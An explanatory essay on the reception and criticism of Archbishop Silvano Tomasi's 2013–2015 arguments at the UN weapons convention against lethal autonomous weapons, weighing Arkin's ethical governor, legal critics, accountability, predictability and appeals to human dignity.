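# Reception and criticism of Archbishop Silvano Tomasi's case against autonomous weapons

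## What did Tomasi argue, and before whom?

Silvano Maria Tomasi, an Italian archbishop whom Pope Francis made a cardinal in 2020, represented the Holy See at the United Nations in Geneva from 2003 to 2016. The Holy See is the central government of the Catholic Church; it has diplomatic relations with states and joins treaties in its own name. Between November 2013 and April 2015, Tomasi addressed four meetings on arms control, arguing that a machine must never decide to kill a human being. He was concerned with autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention and which diplomats call "lethal autonomous weapons systems". The United States Department of Defense uses much the same definition, as de La Rochefoucauld and Saldi report in *The Humanization of Robots and the Robotization of the Human Person*, a 2017 collection of essays and Holy See documents.

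Roboticists, lawyers, philosophers and governments have disputed arguments like Tomasi's. Many of the best-known critics wrote before he spoke or never named him, so their objections apply to his case only where he made the same arguments they criticized.

### The forum and its rules

Tomasi spoke to the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with separate protocols on particular kinds of weapon. Its parties have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014. The Holy See is a non-member observer at the United Nations but a full party to the CCW, one of 128 listed in *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW* by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA).

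The parties decide by consensus, so any single country can block an agreement (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). According to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report of the treaty's review conference in November 2026, and the word was removed. The Holy See can formally block a decision too, but that is of little use to a delegation that wants new rules. Tomasi had to persuade every party, including the states with the most to lose from a ban.

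Much of the debate concerns international humanitarian law, the rules on conduct in armed conflict. The rule of distinction requires attackers to tell fighters and military objects from civilians and civilian objects. The rule of proportionality forbids attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. A machine might manage distinction in easy cases, such as recognising a tank, but proportionality requires weighing lives against military advantage, and there is no common unit for comparing them.

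Meaningful human control is the political demand that people keep real control over each use of force. States have never agreed on a definition. Tomasi did not use the exact phrase in any of his four statements. He spoke of meaningful human "intervention" and "involvement" in 2014 and of "effective" human control in 2015, and the change of wording matters for what he wanted states to prohibit.

### Four statements

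Tomasi's first statement, on 14 November 2013, was mostly about armed drones, which human operators fly from a distance. In *Holy See Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons and Drones*, Tomasi (2013) gave autonomous weapons one paragraph before turning to drones. He said that pre-programmed systems cannot make moral judgements over life and death or comply with "the principle of humanity". That phrase recalls the Martens Clause, a treaty provision dating from 1899 that leaves people under the protection of humanity and public conscience where no specific rule applies, though Tomasi did not cite it. He also supported a proposed mandate for the CCW to start considering autonomous weapons.

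The passage on drones already contains much of Tomasi's later case. He asked who answers for a violation when the pilot sits thousands of miles away, and whether war becomes more attractive when one side runs little risk. He also cited a study in which nearly 30 per cent of drone pilots suffered burnout, and asked that operators have the training, information and time to make sound ethical decisions. He wanted to improve the human decisions behind drone attacks, but with an autonomous weapon no human makes a decision at the moment of attack.

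Tomasi made his main case on 13 May 2014, at the CCW's first meeting of experts on autonomous weapons. Vatican Radio's *Archbishop Tomasi* (2014) gives the full text. His central question was whether machines, even well programmed to comply with the law of war, can truly replace humans in decisions over life and death. "The answer is no," he said. He added that an "ethical governor" would not be sufficient. This was the roboticist Ronald Arkin's term for his proposed software that would stop a robot from firing when an attack would break programmed legal rules. Tomasi did not name Arkin, but he had evidently met the idea and was trying to answer it in advance.

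In *Statement of the Holy See at the Meeting of the States Parties*, delivered on 13 November 2014, Tomasi (2014) spoke only briefly about autonomous weapons, saying he would not repeat the position the Holy See had set out in May. He asked the parties to renew the mandate and to keep an official record of their debates. He also said the issue went beyond the CCW, which is mainly concerned with the law of war, and wanted states to consider the issue's scientific, cultural and economic sides too. The rest of the speech dealt with explosive weapons in towns and, again, with drones. He thought states should not use the new mandate on autonomous weapons as an excuse to ignore drones.

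In April 2015 he returned with a more philosophical text, which Vatican Radio also published in full. It has seven numbered points:

1. People who delegate powers to machines must take care not to become the slaves of their own inventions.
2. Meeting another person's face awakens moral responsibility, an idea that Tomasi took from the philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, and a war from which people are absent removes that encounter.
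3. Applying a norm to a particular case takes prudence, in the sense that Aristotle and Thomas Aquinas gave the word, and algorithms do not easily capture it.
4. Armed robots fascinate people, and states may want them out of a desire for omnipotence more than for a proportionate defence.
5. Those who deploy an autonomous weapon can blame its malfunctions for the harm it does.
6. Nobody can entirely predict what such a machine will do.
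7. Rich countries will gain most from these weapons, and an arms race will consume money that health and education need.

The first and fourth points are about the people who build and own the weapons. Both points would apply even to a robot that never harmed a civilian, and it is hard to see what technical evidence could count for or against them.

### The case, claim by claim

Critics tend to attack one part of this at a time, and the parts do not stand or fall together.

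Tomasi argued most forcefully that machines lack moral judgement and compassion. In 2014 he said that life-and-death decisions call for qualities that are "neither replaceable nor programmable", though he admitted that human beings apply them imperfectly in the heat of war. As evidence, he said that soldiers have an innate aversion to killing, which sometimes leads them to show mercy. He mentioned studies of soldiers' experiences but named none. His speeches did not address the obvious objection that soldiers also feel hatred, and that a machine would not take revenge. The Holy See's mission addressed it in a longer paper dated 16 April 2015, which de La Rochefoucauld and Saldi reprint. The mission replied that a soldier with serious training in the law and in human values can reduce the barbarity of war. That is surely true of some soldiers, but it does not settle how an army of soldiers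 would compare with an army of machines.

The same paper makes a sharper version of the argument from judgement. A good judge or officer must sometimes break the letter of a rule to keep its spirit, and the mission asked how anyone could program a system to break its own rules. This objection is about interpretation and has little to do with compassion.

Tomasi also argued that autonomous weapons could not comply with the law of war, because compliance takes human qualities that they "inherently lack". He added that technical compliance with distinction and proportionality, "even if possible", would not be enough. Better engineering could in principle refute the first claim but not the second, which is about who may decide to kill. An illustration of lawful but wrongful harm appears in the 2015 paper, where the mission described civilians living under machines that hover permanently overhead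 and may strike at any moment. Such a weapon might satisfy every legal test and still traumatise a population. This is a fair example, but a drone with a human pilot can have the same effect, so the example does little to show what is wrong with autonomy in particular.

Tomasi's position on accountability shifted, which critics who quote only one speech will miss. In 2014 he said that delegating the decision to a machine creates an "accountability vacuum" in which it is impossible to hold anyone sufficiently accountable for violations. Writers on the subject usually call this the accountability gap. In 2015 he accepted that overall responsibility would clearly lie with the authority that put the machine into action, and the mission's paper quotes an old legal maxim that whoever acts through another acts himself. He now objected that this authority could always excuse itself by blaming a bug,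 a technical failure or scrambled communications, and that the prospect of impunity might encourage states to use the weapons. The later argument is more modest and easier to defend, but the problem it describes is also easier to remedy, since lawmakers could refuse to accept malfunction as an excuse.

That remedy would leave one part of the 2015 argument intact. Tomasi said that responsibility depends partly on intention, and gave the principle of double effect as an example. Under that principle, an act with both good and bad consequences can be permissible only if the person acting intends the good ones. He did not think the robotics or computing of the time could capture intention in this sense. A defender of the weapons could answer that the relevant intention is the commander's, which exists even if the machine can have none.

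In 2015 Tomasi added an argument about unpredictability. He said that an armed robot can be used only with an assurance that it will never do anything its user has forbidden, and that no program can provide that assurance absolutely. His first reason was the logical limits that theorists of computation have found. He did not specify them, but the most likely candidate is Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no general procedure can tell for every program whether it will halt. Such results rule out a single test that works on all programs, but an engineer may still be able to prove that a particular program stays within bounds. Tomasi's second reason, that complex systems have bugs and hackers break into them, is probably stronger. His standard is very high, since nobody can give an absolute guarantee about a human soldier either.

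Tomasi first argued in 2013 that drones make war too easy. In 2014 he said that leaders hesitate to fight partly because their own soldiers die, and that with "no casualties or tales of horror" on one side, they risk less politically at home. He granted that protecting one's own forces is legitimate. His argument is a prediction about politics, and it applies to any weapon that keeps its user out of danger, including missiles and remotely piloted aircraft. If it is a reason to restrict autonomous weapons, it is also a reason to restrict those. Tomasi seems to have been willing to accept this to some extent, since he kept asking the CCW to take up drones.

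Tomasi's last claim was that the weapons would spread. In 2014 he thought that smaller states and armed groups probably could not develop complex autonomous weapons themselves, but could copy those of larger states without much difficulty. He said the inventor's advantage had been temporary for weapons from crossbows to drones. In 2015 he stressed a widening gap between countries that have autonomous weapons and countries that do not. The two forecasts are in tension, but both could come true if rich countries lead at first and everyone else catches up later.

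### From early action to a limited prohibition

In May 2014 Tomasi asked states to act early, and he gave the CCW's protocol on blinding laser weapons as the model. States adopted that protocol on 13 October 1995 and it took effect on 30 July 1998, according to the United Nations Treaty Collection's *Protocole additionnel à la Convention sur l'interdiction ou la limitation*. The Holy See had consented to it in July 1997, as the Dutch Treaty Database's *Additional Protocol to the Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions* shows. In his speech, Tomasi asked for a "multilateral approach to questioning" autonomous weapons and insisted that meaningful human intervention must always be present. The comparison with the laser protocol suggests a ban, since that protocol is one, but he did not ask for a ban in that speech.

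Alice de La Rochefoucauld, who directs the Catholic foundation that published the 2017 collection, gives a different account. She writes in her introduction that the mission worked from the beginning for a mandate to negotiate a treaty banning autonomous weapons. Its allies, she writes, were the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, the International Committee of the Red Cross and several like-minded governments. The diplomacy may have gone further than the speeches. However, she was writing after the Holy See had begun to call openly for a ban, and her co-editor worked at the mission.

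In April 2015, Tomasi said for the first time that it would be wise to prohibit robotic weapons that have lethal capacity and also escape effective human control. He told the meeting that the prohibition was less about autonomy than about "the conjunction of their lethal capacity with the possibility of loss" of control. This demand is firmer than the one he made in 2014, but it also seems narrower. It might allow a weapon that picks its own targets within limits that its operators have set and can rely on. The same weapon would fail under his May 2014 principle because no human being would take part in the decision to kill.

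The mission's longer paper makes it less clear which weapons the demand covers. In it, the mission defined an autonomous weapon as one that can innovate, adopting behaviour that its user has neither foreseen nor prescribed. Any such weapon can by definition escape control, so all of them fall under the prohibition. The prohibition also covers merely automatic weapons if they have lethal capacity and could slip out of human control. The 2015 demand and the American definition therefore each include some weapons that the other excludes. The demand's scope largely depends on how literally one reads "possibility". Tomasi did not say whether a weapon must carry the absolute guarantee of his sixth point, which would make hardly any armed machine with complex software lawful, or whether reasonable confidence is enough, which would allow many autonomous weapons.

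He made no further statement to the CCW on the subject. Pope Francis named Archbishop Ivan Jurkovič to succeed him on 13 February 2016, as the National Catholic Register's *Pope Francis Names New Permanent Observer to the UN in Geneva* reported, and Jurkovič presented his letter of nomination that April, according to UN Geneva's *New Permanent Observer of the Holy See Presents Letter of Nomination* (2016). The Holy See's working paper of 7 April 2016, *Elements Supporting the Prohibition of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, is therefore not Tomasi's. The mission submitted it a year after his last speech on the subject, and Jurkovič presented it to the CCW on 11 April. In it the mission asked the parties to prohibit autonomous weapons outright, without the condition Tomasi had attached.

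## Would machines that obey the law better than soldiers answer him?

On 13 May 2014, Tomasi told the CCW that an "ethical governor" would not be enough. At the same meeting that day, Ronald Arkin of the Georgia Institute of Technology, the roboticist who had proposed such a governor, debated Noel Sharkey of the University of Sheffield, according to Siegel's *Ron Arkin and Noel Sharkey debate lethal autonomous weapons at UN* (2014). The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *First UN meeting on killer robots* reports that Sharkey chaired a committee of experts that had co-founded the campaign for a ban. Both men had presented their positions seven weeks earlier at a meeting of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which published their papers in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2014).

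Arkin thinks robots could eventually obey the law of war more reliably than soldiers do, and so kill fewer civilians. He published this proposal years before Tomasi made his case, so it was not a reply. If Arkin is right, Tomasi's claim that machines cannot comply with the law is wrong, and his appeal to the mercy of soldiers is much weaker.

### How the governor would permit or block an attack

Arkin took the name from the governor on James Watt's steam engine, which kept the engine within safe limits. His version is software that sits between the part of a robot that proposes an attack and the part that fires. Before it can permit anything, a human being must have authorised lethal force and accepted responsibility for the mission. Each proposed attack then goes through five steps:

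1. The governor turns sensor readings and mission data into simple statements, such as "the target is inside the permitted zone". The attack stops here unless the robot's confidence in its identification of the target passes a threshold that people set before the mission.
2. It compares the statements with a list of prohibitions, some from the law of war and some from the orders for that mission. A single match blocks the attack, and the operator receives the reason.
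3. It looks for an order that positively requires an attack on this kind of target. Without one, the robot holds its fire.
4. It searches the available weapons and firing positions for the combination that would destroy the target with the least harm to civilians and buildings, and discards any that would break a prohibition.
5. It compares the remaining harm with a limit that depends on the target's military importance, on a scale from one to five. For the least important targets the limit is zero. For the most important, even high collateral damage is acceptable.

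Arkin's team tried this on a simulated drone. In one scenario, the drone detected enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as a protected cultural site. In another, an enemy convoy was close to a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a taxi. The governor found a point where the drone could release a 500-pound bomb without hitting either building, and it permitted the attack even though the people in the taxi might die. The team made up the damage limits and weapon data for the test.

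The taxi is a good test of Tomasi's complaint that such a system lacks meaningful human involvement. Somebody had decided in advance how much civilian harm was acceptable for a target of that importance, and recorded it in a table. Human judgement therefore did enter into the attack, but it applied to a class of cases, and nobody looked at this particular taxi.

The team also assumed the hardest part, that a robot can tell combatants from civilians and measure its own certainty. Arkin told the ICRC meeting that his work was "baby-steps" and that he had nothing ready for the field. He supported a moratorium until the technology met international standards, which puts him closer to Tomasi's request for early action than one would expect of an opponent.

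### Fear, anger and the Army's survey

Arkin gives his reasons for optimism in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*. A robot need not protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure of a target. It feels no fear or anger. It can carry sensors that are better than human eyes and combine information from more sources in less time than a person can. It can also avoid "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress bend new information to fit what they already expect. Arkin says this probably played a part when the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. He adds that robots working alongside soldiers could report the soldiers' crimes.

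The point about self-protection is probably his best, since it does not depend on sensors or software that nobody has built. But the pilot of a remotely operated drone is in no danger either. Some participants at the ICRC meeting argued for this reason that weapons under direct human control could bring many of the same benefits. Arkin would reply that drone operators have committed abuses too, as he notes in the same article. Tomasi had warned in 2013 that the absence of danger may instead make operators and commanders more willing to approve strikes that put civilians at risk.

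To show that soldiers leave room for improvement, Arkin relied on a survey that an Army mental health team carried out in Iraq between August and October 2006. The team questioned 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines and held focus groups, as Harben (2007) describes in *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released*. It was the fourth such survey and the first with questions about battlefield ethics, according to the U.S. Army's *Gen. Petraeus Urges Troops to Adhere to Ethical Standards*. About 10 per cent of respondents said they had mistreated non-combatants, which meant damaging property or hitting or kicking someone when it was not necessary. Those with high levels of anger or heavy combat experience were nearly twice as likely to have done so. The answers on attitudes were worse:

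| Answer | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant | 45% | 60% |
| Would allow torture to gather important information | 36% | 39% |
| Had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

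*Stress linked to battlefield misconduct* (Jelinek, 2007) reported that officials chose the units that had seen the most combat, so the survey's figures do not describe American troops in general. The respondents were reporting on themselves, and the 10 per cent figure does not count killings. The survey supports Arkin's view that anger is associated with misconduct, but it cannot show that a robot would do better, because it did not test robots. The Army team recommended better ethics training, which is close to what the Holy See's mission said in 2015 about well-trained soldiers. But the troops who had not known how to respond said they had already received ethical training.

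Tomasi's own evidence was about soldiers' reluctance to kill. Arkin cites the best-known work on that subject, by the American military historian S. L. A. Marshall. Marshall reported in 1947 that, of 400 men he interviewed from the Second World War, only 15 per cent had fired at enemy positions during an engagement, although 80 per cent had had the opportunity. Arkin adds a Korean War study in which half the pilots of one type of fighter plane never fired their guns. He takes such findings as a sign that training fails to produce fighters, where Tomasi would see compassion. The figures alone are consistent with both interpretations, and also with fear.

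Marshall's figure of 15 per cent is in serious doubt. The historian Roger Spiller argued in 1988 that Marshall had probably never collected the systematic data needed to calculate it. The aversion could still be real, since Marshall's work is not the only evidence for it, but his figure is weak support. Tomasi and Arkin could both be right about soldiers, because a man who hesitates to shoot at an armed enemy may still kick a prisoner, or do worse, after a friend has died.

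### The lawyers' standard

In 2013 the legal scholar Michael Schmitt defended autonomous weapons in two articles, *"Out of the Loop"*, which he wrote with Jeffrey Thurnher, and *A Reply to the Critics*. Both came out before Tomasi's first statement, so neither answers him. Schmitt was responding mainly to critics at Human Rights Watch, which replied in *Advancing the Debate on Killer Robots* (2014).

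Schmitt separates weapons that are unlawful in themselves from lawful weapons that are used unlawfully. A weapon is unlawful in itself if nobody could direct it at a lawful target, or if by its nature it causes needless suffering. A rifle is a lawful weapon, though a soldier can use it to murder. Schmitt puts autonomous weapons in the same category, since "[n]ot every battlespace contains civilians". Using a machine that can recognise only warships might be lawful in mid-ocean but unlawful in a harbour. On this view, Tomasi's argument would forbid many uses of autonomous weapons but not the weapons themselves, so he went too far when he said that they inherently lack what compliance requires.

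Human Rights Watch answered by citing the history of cluster munitions. Defenders of these weapons used to say that an army could lawfully fire them at a military target in an empty desert, but armies went on to use them widely in populated areas. That history is a good reason to write a new treaty, but it does not refute Schmitt's reading of the existing law.

Schmitt and Thurnher also hold that people will still make the judgements the law requires, only sometimes earlier. The commander who sends the weapon out must weigh the likely civilian harm beforehand and remains responsible for that decision. Human Rights Watch objects that deciding to deploy a weapon is different from deciding to attack. The commander has to trust a programmer's forecast of how the machine will behave in conditions that neither of them has seen. How much a commander can foresee depends on where the weapon operates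 and for how long. A commander can foresee nearly everything that matters when releasing a weapon for ten minutes over a known column of tanks, but not when leaving it over a city for a month.

Marco Sassòli, a law professor in Geneva, reached a similar conclusion in his paper for the ICRC meeting, which also came before Tomasi's main statement. He could imagine a robot estimating the risk to civilians, but thought military advantage would be harder to estimate because a target's value changes with the commander's plans, so someone would have to keep the machine up to date. He called this the most serious legal argument against weapons that stay fully autonomous for long periods. For the time being, he would confine them to intense fighting against declared enemy forces, where no one needs to weigh proportionality.

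Sassòli told the CCW in 2014 that a machine must recognise the wounded "not like God would do, but like a human being would", as Jeangène Vilmer recalls in *Autonomous Weapon Diplomacy* (2016). It has to be as good as an average soldier, and Sassòli wanted that comparison made for every attack. This makes his test stricter than it sounds, because a machine's excellent record at sea would not count in a village. If a person could carry out the attack better, the machine would have to leave it to them.

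### Unpredictable machines and unpredictable soldiers

Sassòli says openly that his case depends on people always being able to predict what the weapon will do, because otherwise they cannot remain responsible for it. Tomasi denied in 2015 that anyone could be sure of making such predictions. If Tomasi was right, Sassòli's defence fails to meet its own condition, at least for machines that nobody can predict well enough.

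Sharkey made the same point in his ICRC paper. He wrote that automatic target recognition worked only against objects like tanks in the desert and ships at sea, and that methods for judging whether a person was a legitimate target were "not even in the pipeline". He was describing the technology of 2014, and machine vision has improved greatly since. His other reasons have held up better. He argued that enemies would study an autonomous weapon and trick it into striking the wrong things, and that it would meet other machines whose programs are secret, with results no test could cover. He also rejected Arkin's inference from human failure, arguing that people may do badly at a task because the job they were given does not suit human psychology, and that a machine may do no better.

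Sharkey therefore proposed ranking weapons by how much control people keep. He accepted the top two levels, in which a person either deliberates about the target before starting any attack or, one level down, chooses from a list of targets. A program that selects one target and waits for approval could be acceptable if the person has time to think. He rejected systems that leave a person only a short time to veto an attack, and those that attack with no human involvement in the decision. Tomasi gave states nothing as practical, though his principle of meaningful human intervention supports a similar approach.

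Defenders of the weapons reply that soldiers are unpredictable too. "Every human is a wild card," the legal scholar Neha Jain said at the Geneva talks, and armies accept that whenever they send one to fight. Jeangène Vilmer adds that a truly unpredictable weapon would be useless to a commander, so states would not use it. Both were answering an argument that Tomasi shared with many others. Jain's reply works against Tomasi's demand for an absolute guarantee, but less well against the worry about scale. When one soldier panics, the rest of the army usually does not, but a thousand copies of a program contain the same bug and may all fail at once. Jeangène Vilmer's reply assumes that commanders will discover the unpredictability before the war starts.

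The engineer Darren Ansell described a related difficulty at the ICRC meeting. He said that all safety-critical software then flying in aircraft was entirely predictable, in that the same inputs always produced the same output. Many of the better-performing techniques for classifying objects and making decisions lacked this property, and regulators had no way to certify them for releasing weapons. A machine that met Arkin's standard might therefore depend on techniques that regulators could not certify.

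### "The machine did it"

Unpredictability also makes it difficult to assign blame. Christof Heyns, then the UN's investigator of unlawful killings, raised the possibility of an "accountability vacuum" at the ICRC meeting, and Tomasi used the same phrase seven weeks later. Heyns thought humans would still be involved, because somebody always builds the weapon and switches it on. But he expected these people to say "the machine did it", and he thought judges might sympathise. Tomasi made nearly the same prediction in his 2015 objection about excuses. In the text that Vatican Radio (2015) published, he contrasted autonomous weapons with weapons under a human operator, who is "naturally recognized" as responsible. Two years earlier, he had been much less sure that this was true of drones.

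Philosophers had seen the problem well before either of them. Robert Sparrow had considered blaming the programmer, the commanding officer or the machine and found serious difficulties with all three, according to *International Governance of Autonomous Military Robots*, by Marchant, Allenby and colleagues, including Arkin. Arkin's own solution was to settle responsibility in advance. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) describes software designed to advise operators about their responsibility before a mission begins.

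If an officer signs for a machine, investigators know whom to question afterwards, but the signature does not make the officer guilty. A war crime generally requires knowledge or intent, and the officer may have had neither when the machine killed the wrong people. A treaty could, however, make the state pay for the harm whatever the cause. Lawmakers could therefore fairly easily stop governments from using malfunction as an excuse, but doing the same to individual commanders would risk punishing them for accidents. Heyns did see one advantage in the machines, because they record everything they do. This would make it harder to lie about a bug, provided the army hands over the records.

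### A worked example

Invented numbers help to keep the remaining disagreements apart. Suppose that soldiers and machines carry out attacks of the same kind, and that an honest investigator counts the wrongful deaths:

| Invented case | Attacks | Wrongful deaths | Deaths per 100 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | 100 | 5 | 5 |
| Machines, same number of attacks | 100 | 2 | 2 |
| Machines, more attacks | 300 | 6 | 2 |

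Arkin's claim is about the rates in the last column. If the machines' rate is 2 and the soldiers' is 5, he is right about compliance, and he thinks there may even be a moral duty to use the machines. Tomasi's warning that the weapons make war too easy is about the number of attacks, in the column before it. At these rates, the machines do more total harm than the soldiers once they carry out more than 250 attacks. An army that used force three times as often because the machines made it easier would therefore kill more innocent people, even though the machines obey the law better.

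Whether armies would behave like that is an open question. Arkin lists the lower threshold for war among the counterarguments to his proposal. Jeangène Vilmer says this effect "remains to be proved", because war keeps its economic and strategic risks even when soldiers stay at home. More attacks are also not always worse, since some of the extra 200 might stop an invasion. But the forecast can matter without being certain, and comparing error rates leaves it out.

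Public data cannot settle whether autonomous weapons would obey the law better than soldiers. To replace the invented numbers, researchers would need to know which strikes went ahead without human approval, which of the resulting deaths were wrongful, and how soldiers would have done in the same conditions. Jeangène Vilmer points out that a piloted Reaper drone and an autonomous one would differ in their software but look the same from outside. This problem affects reports from recent wars as much as it affected the forecasts of 2014. Armies may hold the necessary records, but an outsider who sees only the wreckage cannot tell whether a human approved the strike.

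If the machines carried out 300 attacks without a single wrongful death, Arkin's hopes would have come true. Umbrello, De Bellis and Torres argue that sufficiently advanced autonomous weapons could become the only ethical means of waging war. Tomasi would still object, because his complaint also covers the enemy soldiers whom the machines killed lawfully without any person deciding on their deaths. His objection holds at any error rate. But in this example, keeping soldiers in charge would lead to five innocent deaths in every hundred attacks, and Tomasi never said in his speeches whether his principle justified those deaths.

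## Is the appeal to humanity and conscience a sound argument?

Tomasi's objection that no person makes the decision to kill would hold even if machines never broke the law of war. Diego Mauri notes in *The Holy See's Position on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* that few other opponents of the weapons frame the issue this way. Most point to what machines do badly, whereas the Holy See asks whether it is permissible to remove humans from the decision at all.

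Mauri, a lawyer at the University of Florence, served in the Holy See's delegation to the CCW's later expert talks. He says his opinions are not necessarily the Holy See's. Unlike most writers in this dispute, he addresses Tomasi's speech directly.

Tomasi never set the argument out formally. A fair reconstruction would be:

1. Every human being has a dignity that even an enemy soldier keeps in war.
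2. Killing someone respects that dignity only if a person who understands what killing means has decided on that death.
3. When an autonomous weapon selects someone and fires, no such person has decided on that death.
4. Killing people with autonomous weapons therefore violates their dignity, however accurate and lawful the attack.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic has to reject one of them. The conclusion covers only attacks on people. A weapon that shoots down incoming missiles raises other questions, which Mauri leaves aside.

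### Where religious belief is needed

Catholics have a theological reason to believe in the enemy's dignity. Pope Francis told military chaplains in 2015 that an enemy soldier is "a person endowed with intrinsic dignity, created by God in his image". An atheist cannot accept that reason but can reach the same belief in other ways. Immanuel Kant held that persons are ends in themselves, whom nobody may use merely as a means. Mauri cites the legal scholar Ozlem Ulgen, who applies this principle to autonomous weapons. Another legal scholar, Thompson Chengeta, starts from *ubuntu*, an African tradition in which nobody can be human in isolation.

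It is harder to show that dignity requires a human to make the decision to kill, and religion helps less than one might expect. Someone can believe that God made the enemy in his image and still think that only the justice of the killing matters. Two secular writers whom Mauri quotes try to supply the missing argument. Peter Asaro argues that killing a human being has meaning only if it is intentional, done for a reason and a purpose. A machine can act when certain conditions hold, but it cannot understand the significance of what it does. Christof Heyns argued from the victim's side. He wrote that a person in a computer's sights is "literally reduced to numbers", and in his 2013 report to the UN he compared the weapons to a "mechanized pesticide". That report came out months before Tomasi's first statement, and in 2017 the Holy See's delegation used much the same language when it told the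 CCW that a human person is only a datum to a machine.

Heyns's image is vivid but proves less than it seems to, because a guided missile also tracks its target as numbers, and a soldier with a thermal sight may see only a warm patch. Asaro asks the question that matters, which is whether anyone regards the target as a person. But his answer is open to the same objection as Tomasi's point about double effect, namely that the relevant intention may be the commander's.

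### An undefined word and a bombing

Jean-Baptiste Jeangène Vilmer, who took part in the CCW's April 2016 meeting, complains in *Autonomous Weapon Diplomacy* that its ethics panel included no philosophers and that speakers invoked "human dignity" and the "conscience of humanity" without defining either. He calls such terms "vague and grandiose words", a phrase he borrows from the French thinker Raymond Aron.

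He then says someone could have asked Heyns whether an indiscriminate bombardment by humans is always a lesser violation of dignity than a targeted strike by an autonomous weapon, even if the bombardment kills far more civilians. He does not direct this question at the Holy See, but the Holy See makes the claim he is testing.

The complaint about definitions is fair, and one of the Holy See's allies partly concedes it. Dominique Lambert, the Belgian philosopher who wrote the main essays in the collection by de La Rochefoucauld and Saldi, admits that respect for human dignity is "often undefined", though he points out that national and international law already rest on it. He proposes that people should use technology only in ways compatible with "what we define to be a human person", but that phrase needs defining too. Vague terms can still be useful in law, as proportionality is to armies,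 which apply it all the time. But they work best where people agree on the clear cases, such as that torture violates dignity. People disagree about whether killing by autonomous weapon does, so an appeal to dignity cannot settle the dispute without further argument.

The bombing question does less damage than it seems to, because indiscriminate bombardment is already a crime and the Holy See can condemn both attacks without ranking them. A harder version would compare two lawful attacks on the same military target. Suppose a piloted strike would probably kill ten civilians and an autonomous one would probably kill two. The Holy See could tell the commander to hold fire, but sometimes that also leads to deaths. Or it could say that some acts are wrong whatever the consequences, as Catholic moral teaching says of deliberately killing the innocent. Jeangène Vilmer calls this kind of position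 "a belief without reason", though he says he is speaking as a consequentialist, someone who judges acts by their results. Consequentialism is also a philosophical commitment, and he does not defend it there.

Even so, the prohibition would do serious harm, because eight more civilians would die so that a human could make the decision about enemy soldiers who will die in either attack.

The civilians would presumably choose the machine. In *Robots and respect*, Robert Sparrow discusses a real case of this kind. Brian Williams had argued that people in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred American drone strikes to operations by the Pakistani army, which were much more destructive. Sparrow answers that a choice between two threats is hardly consent, and that a soldier who negligently kills two civilians can't excuse himself by saying that others usually kill three. Both points are sound, but neither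 helps a commander choose between two lawful attacks.

### Sparrow, Jenkins and Purves

Sparrow's 2016 paper is the most careful attempt to show that autonomous weapons are disrespectful in themselves. He argues against Arkin and other defenders of the weapons without relying on theology. He starts from the American philosopher Thomas Nagel's view that, even in war, whatever we intentionally do to another person must be aimed "at him as a subject". Killing can meet this standard if a relationship between persons remains, in which the attacker recognises what makes the other a legitimate target. Sparrow writes that this relationship seems to be missing when an autonomous weapon launches an attack, because in some fundamental sense nobody decides whether the target should live or die.

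Sparrow then finds a serious problem with his own argument. The robot may be only a tool, in which case the relationship is between its victims and the officer who sent it. The officer does not know who they will be, but neither does an officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away. A landmine is an even closer comparison, because whom it will kill is still undetermined when a soldier lays it. If respect is possible with those weapons, it is hard to see why autonomy should rule it out. Sparrow suspects that a sophisticated machine might interrupt the officer's intention, but he accepts that some of the planned weapons will have no agency.

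Sparrow therefore turns to what killing by robot expresses. Mutilating an enemy's corpse causes no suffering, yet it is a war crime because it shows contempt for the dead person's humanity. What counts as mutilation depends partly on custom. Sparrow cites a survey that found strong public hostility to robots licensed to kill, and concludes that people already see being killed by one as treatment fit for vermin. He admits that an argument from convention is "(much) weaker" than opponents of the weapons might like, but thinks it is enough to justify a treaty.

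Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves replied in the same journal with *Robots and Respect* (2016), which has the same main title as the paper it answers. They call the distinction between autonomous weapons and accepted ones "illusory". They also argue that if an army may send soldiers, and expects autonomous weapons to kill fewer civilians, then sending the weapons is consistent with respect. Sparrow answered in a three-page rejoinder, *Robots as "Evil Means"?* (2016). His later *Robots and Respect Revisited* extends the subject from weapons to whole military operations.

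Jenkins and Purves seem to be right about the deeper distinction, since Sparrow's own comparison with missiles and mines supplies most of their argument. Their objection has less force against the appeal to convention. A gesture can be an insult in one country and harmless in another, but it is still wrong to use it where it is an insult. Conventions change, however, and not always for good reasons. In 1139 the Second Lateran Council, a gathering of Catholic bishops, condemned the use of crossbows and bows against Christians as "hateful to God". Mauri explains that crossbows let untrained peasants shoot down knights, which a chivalric society found intolerable, so public revulsion protected rank at least as much as humanity.

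Tomasi could not have been satisfied with an argument based on convention. He said that the human factor in these decisions "can never be replaced", and he surely meant this to hold even if public opinion changed.

### Nobody decided on this death

Holy See diplomats often insist that machines are mere objects. Archbishop Ettore Balestrero, who now holds Tomasi's old post, told the CCW's expert group in 2024 that machines "cannot truly think, feel, decide, or be held accountable" (Vatican News, *Holy See urges ethical oversight of lethal autonomous weapons*, 2024). According to Word on Fire, a Catholic media organisation, he also distinguishes choices, which a machine can make, from decisions, which require ethical deliberation. Pope Leo XIV likewise said in October 2026 that "machines are tools, not persons" (Constantin, *Pope Leo wants to disarm AI*, 2026).

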